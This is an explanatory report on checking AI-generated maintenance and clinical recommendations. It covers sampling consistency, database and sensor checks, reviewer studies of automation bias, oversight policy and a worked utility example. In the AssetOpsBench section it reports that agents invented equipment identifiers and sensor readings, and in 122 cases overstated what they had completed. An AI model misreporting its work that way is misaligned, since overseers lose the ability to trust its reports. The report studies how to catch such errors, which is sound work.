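A model that grades other models has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grading model overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, because it marked mistakes as correct when it would have made them itself. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same developer as the grading model.

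### Asking the same model again

Repeated sampling puts the same question to one model several times. The model chooses each word partly at random, so an answer it is unsure of may change from run to run. (Developers can turn this randomness off, in which case the runs agree almost automatically and their agreement means little.)

Counting different answers is harder when the answers are sentences, because "the refrigerant is leaking" and "the system is losing refrigerant" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kaddour and colleagues credit to Kuhn and others in 2023, measures how much the meaning varies:

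1. Ask the question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can make this judgment.
3. Calculate the share p of answers in each group.
4. Add up −p × ln(p) over the groups.

Suppose a planner asks ten times why a chiller has low pressure. Six answers mean a refrigerant leak, three a blocked filter and one a faulty sensor. The semantic entropy is

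−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if no two did. The planner can send cases with high entropy to an engineer.

Neither semantic entropy nor simple agreement between runs can detect an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in every run on 10% of questions. On the other 90%, it makes a random error in one run out of ten, and no two of these random errors match. A single run is wrong 19% of the time. If the planner accepts an answer only when three runs agree, this removes the random errors, but 13% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

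Requiring ten runs to agree makes this worse. The model repeats its false belief in every run, so the belief has zero semantic entropy and still passes every time, but a right answer now fails if any of the ten runs makes an error. The planner accepts only 41% of the answers, and 24% of those are wrong. Taking the most common of the ten answers would be better, but the error rate would still be at least 10%.

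Asking a model a changed version of a question reveals more than asking the same question again. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules that engineers had drawn up for equipment such as boilers and chillers. Each question gives the sensor conditions that triggered a rule and asks about the right inspection or repair. With ten answer options, Claude Opus 4.6 got 58.7% of the questions right in their original form and 59.9% after the researchers changed the wording and the order of the options, but it got only 48.0% right in both forms.

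The model was therefore wrong both times on about 29% of the questions, so comparing its two answers could miss up to three quarters of its errors on the reworded questions.

### Looking up the facts

A recommendation usually contains statements that software can check without a language model. For example, software can check "Chiller 6 has had 14 alarms this year" by looking up Chiller 6 in the asset register to confirm it exists, then querying the event log to count its alarms this year.

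These checks can catch errors that agents make. Patel and colleagues tested seven models on 141 tasks in AssetOpsBench, the simulated maintenance environment, and the best, GPT-4.1, completed 65%. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports that the failures included invented equipment identifiers, wrong counts and made-up sensor readings. Patel and colleagues also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. If an agent claims to have created a work order, software can check whether the order exists.

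Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had the model write database queries instead of counting. They put the equipment, sensors and events into a knowledge graph, a database that stores the links between its entries. They report that GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82%, which would remove about half of the failures, but the two figures come from different scoring methods. With the same scoring rubric, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which would remove about a sixth, although a different model did the grading. They were also testing their own company's product, and they revised the model's instructions twice, which raised its pass rate on these tasks from 55% to 83%.

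A query returns the same result each time it runs on the same data, but it can be written to retrieve the wrong thing. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru give the example of counting one chiller's events in 2019, but the query they print has no date condition, so it would count events from every year. They may have shortened it for the page, but a planner who saw only the count would have no reason to doubt it. For a count that matters, an engineer should write and test the query once, and the model should supply only the machine and the dates.

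Existence checks have a similar gap. Manrique and colleagues found that only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct, and the rest were either wrong or nonexistent. A lookup would catch the nonexistent provisions but accept a real one that has nothing to do with the case, just as an asset register would accept a neighboring pump's identifier. A lookup can also reject a correct recommendation if two systems use different names for the same equipment, such as "CH06" and "Chiller-6".

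The database has to be independent too. When the graph had no entry for a type of machine, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had a language model add that machine's failure modes to the database, and answers based on those entries met the benchmark's criteria in 72 of 88 cases. They labelled each of these entries as model-generated. Without that label, a later check could compare a model's claim with another model's guess and record a match.

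Engineers' rules can serve as a check in the same way. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance system called Condition Insight, whose developers compared a language model's classifications with those of a separate set of rules. Agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.91 after they tightened the constraints in the model's instructions. The model may have improved, but if the new instructions led it to follow the same rules, agreement would rise even where the rules are wrong.

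### Second sensors and physical limits

A database query can confirm what a sensor recorded, but not whether the sensor was working. In the AssetOpsBench question about forecasting a chiller's energy use, the experts took its zero power readings to mean it was not running, but a sensor stuck at zero would have produced the same record. The building also records water flow and temperature. If water had been leaving the chiller colder than it entered, the power readings would have been wrong.

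When two sensors measure the same thing, the check needs a tolerance. If each temperature sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7°C and will stay within 1.4°C about 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests a fault but doesn't show which sensor has it. Comparing the sensors also won't reveal a fault they share, such as a bad data logger or calibration against the same faulty instrument.

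Physical laws can link different measurements. The heat a chiller removes from water is

heat removed = flow × 4.19 × drop in temperature

with the heat in kilowatts, the flow in kilograms per second and the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 kilograms per second and a drop of 5°C, that is about 420 kW. If an agent bases its advice on a cooling output of 700 kW, then either its figure or one of the measurements is wrong.

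Remaining life also has limits. It can't be negative, and without a repair it should fall by about a day each day if the machine's workload stays the same. Suppose a model predicts that a bearing has 40 days left on one Monday and 55 days left on the next. The first prediction implies 33 days left on the second Monday, so the predictions differ by 22 days and at least one is wrong by 11 days or more. The second may be more accurate because it uses more data, so the planner should investigate the change rather than simply reject the higher figure.

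A prediction that appears to violate a physical limit can be correct. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists capacity regeneration as the main source of error in predicting the life of lithium-ion batteries. A battery can recover some capacity after a rest, so its estimated life can rise without a repair. A limit that rules out such rises works for bearings but would give false alarms on batteries.

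### Which maintenance errors these checks would catch

PHMForge gives agents 39 specialised tools and tests them on 99 tasks, such as predicting remaining life or classifying a fault. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 80.8%. Without the specialised tools it completed only 25%, so most of its success depended on the tools' calculations. Most failures came from calling the right tools in the wrong order, which happened in 23% of runs.

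In DiagnosticIQ, De Silva and colleagues found a different weakness when they reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that a condition such as "temperature above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added "none of the above" as an option. The original repair no longer followed from the rule, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time, even though it had the highest score on the ordinary questions (73.6%, averaged over types of equipment). None of the eight models tested chose "none of the above" on more than 24% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the form of a rule without evaluating its condition. Software can evaluate the condition reliably, then check whether engineers listed the recommended repair under a rule that the readings trigger.

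The table matches errors from the three benchmarks with possible checks. The last two columns are inferences from the nature of each error, not results from testing the checks.

| Error | Benchmark | Possible check | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented equipment identifier | AssetOpsBench | Look it up in the asset register | A real identifier for the wrong machine |
| Wrong count of events | AssetOpsBench | Recount with a tested query | Events that nobody recorded |
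| Made-up sensor reading | AssetOpsBench | Retrieve the stored reading | A stored reading from a faulty sensor |
| False claim that a task is complete | AssetOpsBench | Look for the result in the system | A completed task with a wrong result |
| Repair that doesn't fit the reversed condition | DiagnosticIQ | Evaluate the rule in software | The wrong choice among repairs listed for that rule |
| Bearing life outside the valid range | PHMForge | Apply upper and lower limits | A possible but wrong figure |
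| Tools used in the wrong order | PHMForge | Compare the log with the required order | A wrong conclusion after the right steps |
| Engine data used for both training and testing | PHMForge | Compare the two lists of engines | Differences between the test engines and the user's own |
| Wrong severity for a motor fault | PHMForge | None of these; inspect the motor | |

Li and colleagues found that the main error for turbofan engines was training on test data, at a rate of 27%, and the main error for motors was misjudging severity, at a rate of 31%. Physical limits on the output would catch neither error, because a prediction from a model trained on test data looks normal, and "moderate damage" is as physically possible as "severe damage".

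### Consistent with every record and still wrong

Checking an agent's recommendations also cannot catch a fault in a machine the agent never mentioned. If the agent overlooks a failing pump, there is no identifier to look up and no predicted life to compare with a limit. Software could apply the engineers' rules to every machine, including those the agent left out, but it would find only the faults that the rules describe.

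A recommendation can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an agent advises replacing the bearing on pump 14 because of three vibration alarms in a month. The pump exists, the log contains three alarms, a second sensor confirms the vibration, and the predicted life is within limits. The cause could still be a misaligned shaft, which would produce the same alarms and soon wear out the new bearing. De Silva and colleagues give a similar example from a data centre, where an operator may have to work out which of several faults set off an alert. A belt may be slipping, the vanes may be at the wrong angle, or one of two valves may be blocked or shut. Querying the sensor data can't identify the cause if the possible causes produce the same readings.

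If most errors are of this kind, a planner should therefore trust a recommendation only slightly more after it passes these checks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the checks catch 50 of them without rejecting any good ones. Of the 950 that pass, 150 are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 16%. The checks are worth running because they take little effort, but to find the other 150 errors, a mechanic would have to open the pump or measure its shaft alignment.

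## How often do human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Many organisations have a person approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. In experiments with deliberately wrong advice, professionals have caught anywhere from about a fifth to well over half of the errors. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the model lacks, and worst when they have only the same image or text as the model.

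The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite other evidence. It can lead a planner to make an error of commission, such as approving a sound bearing for replacement because the model recommended it, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a failing pump because the model didn't flag it. Reviewing a list of recommendations can prevent only errors of commission, since the unflagged pump isn't on the list.

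### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

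In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly and, for this study, the share of falsely marked scans that readers rated as unremarkable.

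| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop in the mammogram figures may come from right suggestions raising the figures in the first column. The brain scan study compared the same scans with and without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice more directly, but it has only 30 ratings in each cell.

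Doctors who use language models also miss planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20.

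That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Reading a flawed recommendation probably had an even larger effect, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers did better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without a model. The trial used errors the model actually made, which occurred in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the wrong prediction. The 12 exclude cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors.

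Reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare, because they come to trust a system that is nearly always right. These studies can't show whether this happens, because researchers chose the planted errors, which may be more or less plausible than the errors a real model makes.

Wrong advice also misleads people when it isn't labelled as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it had that label, so removing the word "AI" from a recommendation is unlikely to make reviewers more careful.

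### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The Allegheny County tool provides evidence from real work. After the county began using it, a fault in its database queries returned some inputs as zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

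Screeners did well when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals they looked into, compared with 15% of the rest. The county withholds the score from investigators, so their findings are fairly independent evidence that the screeners chose well.

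The results were weaker when the score was too high. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the software marked the referral as a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Screeners declined 43% of the referrals that had this mark only because of the fault, but they also declined 34% of all referrals with the mark. Declining a correctly scored referral isn't necessarily an error, since a screener may know, for example, that someone visited the family last week. But the gap between the two rates suggests that screeners had only a modest ability to pick out inflated scores.

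The screeners didn't ignore the tool. Among referrals that qualified for mandatory investigation under the correct scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% after. This matters because screeners who ignored the tool completely would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the information and experience the screeners had besides the score. The screeners heard the caller's account, which the model never received, and they could open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even when the faulty query had returned a zero. They had also all learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who starts the job with the score on the screen may not develop the same habit of reading the records.

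The radiologists had much less information than the screeners for checking the AI, because they were looking at the same image it had supposedly read. A maintenance planner who sees only the sensor log behind a recommendation is in a similar position, while a mechanic who can listen to the pump is closer to the screeners' position.

### When a person and a model do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

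| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against the better, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Pair against the better, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Pair against the better, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
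| Pair against the better, creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, and two of the tasks gave opposite results. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 73%. At identifying birds, people alone got 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results, but they didn't test this directly.

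The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most predate current language models, and their results varied enormously. Later trials with language models fit the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which the median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output first or second, but doctors using AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

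If a utility's model ranks pipes better than its staff can, letting staff overrule the model using the same records would therefore probably reduce accuracy on average. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a utility may care much more about some mistakes than others.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. That stops 20 errors and overturns 38 sound recommendations (4% of 950). If M is the cost of an error that gets through and R is the cost of rejecting a sound recommendation, the review is worth doing when

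20 × M > 38 × R

which means that M has to be more than 1.9 times R. The general condition is

M / R > f(1 − e) / (c × e)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of sound ones the reviewer rejects. The next table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the model's error rate.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors stopped | Sound recommendations overturned | M must exceed |
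|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 0.4 × R |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 1.9 × R |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 9.9 × R |

A reviewer who helped with an early version of a model may therefore do more harm than good after the model improves, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

The harm from a missed error or a wrongful rejection depends on the decision. When a model recommends digging up a pipe, a missed error costs Flint about $2,500 for a needless dig, while a wrongful rejection leaves a lead pipe in the ground. The wrongful rejection is probably worse, so this reviewer would do more harm than good at an error rate of 5%. If the model recommends keeping a helicopter in service, a missed error could cause a crash, while a wrongful rejection leads to an inspection. Review would then be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%.

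The reviewer's time also counts. At five minutes per recommendation, 1,000 of them take 83 hours, or about four hours for each error stopped.

The condition applies only if a rejection is final. If the organisation treats the reviewer's 58 rejections as requests for an inspection, and the inspections are reliable, it loses sound recommendations only through delay. The 58 inspections would find 20 errors, a rate of about 34%, compared with the 5% expected from inspecting at random. They would still miss the 30 errors that the reviewer approved.

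### What explanations and citations do

An explanation could help a reviewer by exposing bad reasoning, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes several experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one of these experiments, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

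Citations seem more useful than explanations because a reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested AI answers with citations on 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

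The outcome depended strongly on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

On questions that three doctors had rated, the model was right 93% of the time when a majority found support in the sources, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But when a wrong answer passed the source check, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, so a doctor already persuaded by a wrong answer may have read its sources more generously. With only 23 and 25 cases, the percentages are uncertain, though chance is unlikely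 to explain such a large gap.

A genuine source can seem to support a wrong answer when it is correct about a different case. For example, a manual may correctly link vibration to bearing wear, but the pump being checked has a misaligned shaft. Reviewers should therefore also check whether the conditions the source describes apply to the machine in question.

### Comparing review designs

A reviewer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the model's can't simply copy it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, the group that judged first was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the group that judged first was right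 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group.

If those differences are real, judging first gains 4 points on the AI's errors and loses 2 points on everything else, so it raises overall accuracy only if

4e > 2(1 − e)

which means that the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the tradeoff agrees with earlier research. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice, and that experts who judge first also make less use of AI advice that is more accurate than they are. The veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's view. Judging first makes most sense where accepting a wrong recommendation costs much more than rejecting a sound one.

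Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's recommendation can still be misled by it. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the model contradicted.

Inflated confidence figures are a good reason to hide them, but there is little evidence that hiding them helps. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A yes-or-no flag may matter more. In the study *Who Goes First?*, a red triangle marked any finding that the AI gave at least 60% confidence. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of findings with a confidence of 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. A few points of confidence can't justify such a large difference, so the radiologists were probably responding to the triangle. Among radiologists who made their own judgments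 before seeing the triangles, the figures were 40% and 25%.

Replacing the model's stated confidence with an outside measure has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

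The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which one helped. It may also have overstated the traffic light's benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason to expect other language models to make the same ones. In practice, several models often make the same mistake. The light would then be green, which might make the reviewer more likely to accept the mistake.

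**Planting known errors.** The 40% in the reviewer example is invented, and few organisations know the real figure for their staff. They can measure it by adding recommendations they know are wrong to the review queue. The first three steps below come from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems as judges of scientific work, and the rest adapt the protocol to a queue of recommendations.

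1. Establish the right answer for a past case without using the model.
2. Keep the verified version.
3. Change one thing in it, such as the machine's identifier or the predicted remaining life.
4. Put the altered recommendation in the reviewer's queue in the usual format.
5. Record whether the reviewer rejects it.
6. Withdraw it before anyone acts on it.

If reviewers reject 20 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 28% to 54%. The organisation can then estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If they also rejected 20 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 50 in total, of which about 30 were missed. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the number missed could be anywhere from 17 to 51.

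This works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A plausible misdiagnosis is harder to plant and harder to find than a wrong identifier. Planting 50 errors among 1,000 recommendations that already contain 50 doubles the error rate, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. *Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. Running the same comparison with staff would show whether they catch more errors when told to look for them.

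**Limiting caseload.** The evidence for giving reviewers fewer recommendations and more time is mostly indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work linking time pressure to over-reliance. They also mention that the call screeners had time to inspect the records. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. With so few cases of automation bias, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency. These studies don't establish a daily case limit, but an organisation that plants errors could set its own by comparing catch rates on busy and quiet days.

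### Do oversight rules assume an ability that people lack?

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All 41 allow an agency to use an algorithm on the understanding that a person can correct it.

Green argues that research shows people follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. In a later bail study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which supports Green's argument. Green also gives a reason to expect such results. Agencies adopt an algorithm because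 it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, and judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one.

His second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the person who approved its output. In one of his examples, police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

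The Allegheny screeners are the best counterexample, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that organisations should leave staff free to override the system, because technical faults are always a risk. Average accuracy gives little weight to that risk. A reviewer who is no better than the model on ordinary cases may still notice when a family with a long history has a score that implies none. Without a reviewer, the fault would have affected the decision in every case with a wrong score.

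In the dermatology study, the doctors corrected far more of their own answers than they spoiled. Those corrections show the model helping the doctors rather than the doctors catching its errors, so the study is not another counterexample. The model alone was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions with three ratings, compared with 83% for the doctors' final answers across the whole study. The two figures cover slightly different questions, but the doctors would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer the model gave.

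Another possible reply to Green's argument is that experiments exaggerate the problem, because participants have less at stake than they would at work. Some field evidence fits this. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But the trial didn't measure whether doctors caught the chatbot's errors, so it is only a partial reply.

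Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions. He accepts that better designs, such as having people judge first, could improve oversight, but he leaves open how much. The nudge trial is some evidence that they can. He wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify doing so in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the human overseers catch.

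Green's demand also seems reasonable for operational decisions, and easier to meet than when he wrote, because an organisation can plant errors in its own review queue and report the share that reviewers catch. His argument is weaker where the reviewer can gather new evidence. A foreman who looks at the exposed pipe only has to recognise lead to reject a wrong recommendation, even if the model is better at predicting what pipes are made of.

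## How do these checks fit together in one decision procedure?

An organisation can run these checks in a fixed order and put the most effort into decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. The example here is an electricity utility with 5,000 transformers, the devices that change voltage between the power lines and the customer. The utility and all its figures are invented.

A model reads each transformer's age, load, temperature and repair history. This year it recommends replacing 100 transformers and inspecting 200 others, and it flags nothing about the remaining 4,700. A language model writes up each recommendation and adds a stated confidence. One write-up advises replacing unit 2217, which supplies a hospital, because of electrical arcing inside the tank (92%). The utility then takes seven steps:

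1. Record the recommendation and what would prove it wrong.
2. Set the depth of checking by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Confirm the inputs.
4. Run a test that doesn't depend on the model's data.
5. Get a reviewer's judgment.
6. Test some unflagged transformers at random.
7. Log the outcome.

### Checking unit 2217

Arcing and overheating break down a transformer's oil into gases, which a laboratory can measure in an oil sample by dissolved-gas analysis. *The Power of Dissolved Gas-in-Oil Analysis*, from the electrical testing company Doble, explains that acetylene starts to form only at hot spots above 700°C. The normal level is below 5 parts per million (ppm), but even 1 ppm may be serious in a new transformer or when acetylene first appears in an older one.

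An acetylene reading of 3 ppm could therefore be harmless in a unit that has shown it for years but alarming in one that had none last year. A planner who hasn't set a criterion in advance could read it either way. For unit 2217, the planner writes down that two samples taken a week apart with no detectable acetylene would count as proof that the unit isn't arcing.

The depth of checking depends on what happens if the recommendation is wrong:

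| Recommendation | Cost if wrong | Can the utility undo it? | Checks before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an oil sample early | One wasted visit | Nothing to undo | Confirm the unit's identity |
| Replace a transformer | $60,000 | Only if it keeps the old unit | Inputs, gas test, reviewer |
| Keep a suspect transformer in service | $460,000 if it fails | No | Inputs, gas test, reviewer and a second test |

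Stated confidence doesn't affect which row applies. A recommendation to keep the hospital's transformer running gets every check even at 99% confidence, while a recommendation to take an oil sample gets almost none even at 55%. Aviation has a similar principle. *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) is guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, on using sensor data for maintenance decisions. Under this guidance, certification starts with how critical the monitored system is, and operators consider this in every later phase. SAE International's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2024) matches the required integrity of engine monitoring to the consequences for the aircraft.

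Confirming the inputs includes confirming that the oil sample is usable. The Electricity Forum's *Advancements in Dissolved Gas Analysis* warns that gas can leak out of a transformer, which could make a faulty unit look healthy. One sign of a leak is an oxygen-to-nitrogen ratio that stays above 0.2 when it should be lower. A healthy unit can also seem to be developing a fault after degassing, a treatment that removes gas from the oil, because gas left in the paper insulation seeps back into the oil. The article therefore advises leaving out samples from the 6 to 12 months after degassing.

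The gas test is independent of the model because the model doesn't use gas readings. If it did, a new sample could reveal a bad reading but not a bad interpretation of the reading, and the utility would need a different test, such as an electrical one. The reviewer then compares the results with any information the model couldn't have had, such as a recent repair missing from the records, and gives a judgment before seeing the model's.

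For the audit, the utility runs the gas test on 300 of the 4,700 unflagged transformers, chosen at random. If these tests find no faults, the utility can be 95% confident that testing all 4,700 would find faults in fewer than 47. The audit costs $150,000, which is less than one failure in service would cost.

The log has to show why each transformer came out of service, because otherwise nobody can later work out how often the forecasts were right. According to its Inspector General, one of the US Defense Department's difficulties with predictive maintenance is that it lacks a standard way to distinguish parts removed because of a forecast from other removed parts. Opening the old units also reveals outcomes that replacing them would otherwise hide. Boeing says detailed teardowns of parts removed early are one way it researches and validates its diagnostics.

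### When a $500 test pays

Suppose 30 of the 100 recommended replacements are unneeded. The gas test costs $500 and correctly clears 80% of the unneeded ones, and each cancelled replacement saves $60,000. The gain per recommendation is

0.30 × 0.80 × $60,000 − $500 = $13,900

This leaves out the test's other possible error, clearing a transformer that really is about to fail. A failure in service costs $460,000, including the new transformer, and a planned replacement would have cost $60,000, so each wrong clearance has a net cost of $400,000. If the test wrongly clears 5% of the 70 needed replacements, the result is

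$13,900 − 0.70 × 0.05 × $400,000 = −$100

If it wrongly clears 2%, the result is a gain of $8,300. In general,

gain = u × c × S − t − (1 − u) × w × L

where u is the share of replacements that are unneeded, c is the share of those the test catches, S is the saving on each, t is the price of the test, w is the share of needed replacements it wrongly clears, and L is the net loss on each of those.

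So a test that correctly identifies 95% of failing transformers loses money in this example. The test's price matters much less than its wrong clearances. Doubling the price to $1,000 would add $500 per recommendation, while each additional percentage point of wrong clearances costs $2,800.

w is also the hardest of these numbers to measure. To support a claim that w is under 5%, a utility needs at least 60 failing transformers, none of which the test wrongly cleared. It would have to replace and open the cleared units to find any wrong clearances. A single utility will probably need results from other fleets.

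It can also run a second test before cancelling a replacement. Suppose the gas test wrongly clears 5% of faulty units, so about 27.5 of the 100 units are cleared, 24 correctly and 3.5 wrongly. Running a $5,000 electrical test on each cleared unit costs $137,500. If that test catches half of the wrong clearances and raises no false alarms, it avoids $700,000 in losses, and the result changes from a loss of $100 per recommendation to a gain of about $5,500. This works only if the electrical test doesn't miss the same faults as the gas test.

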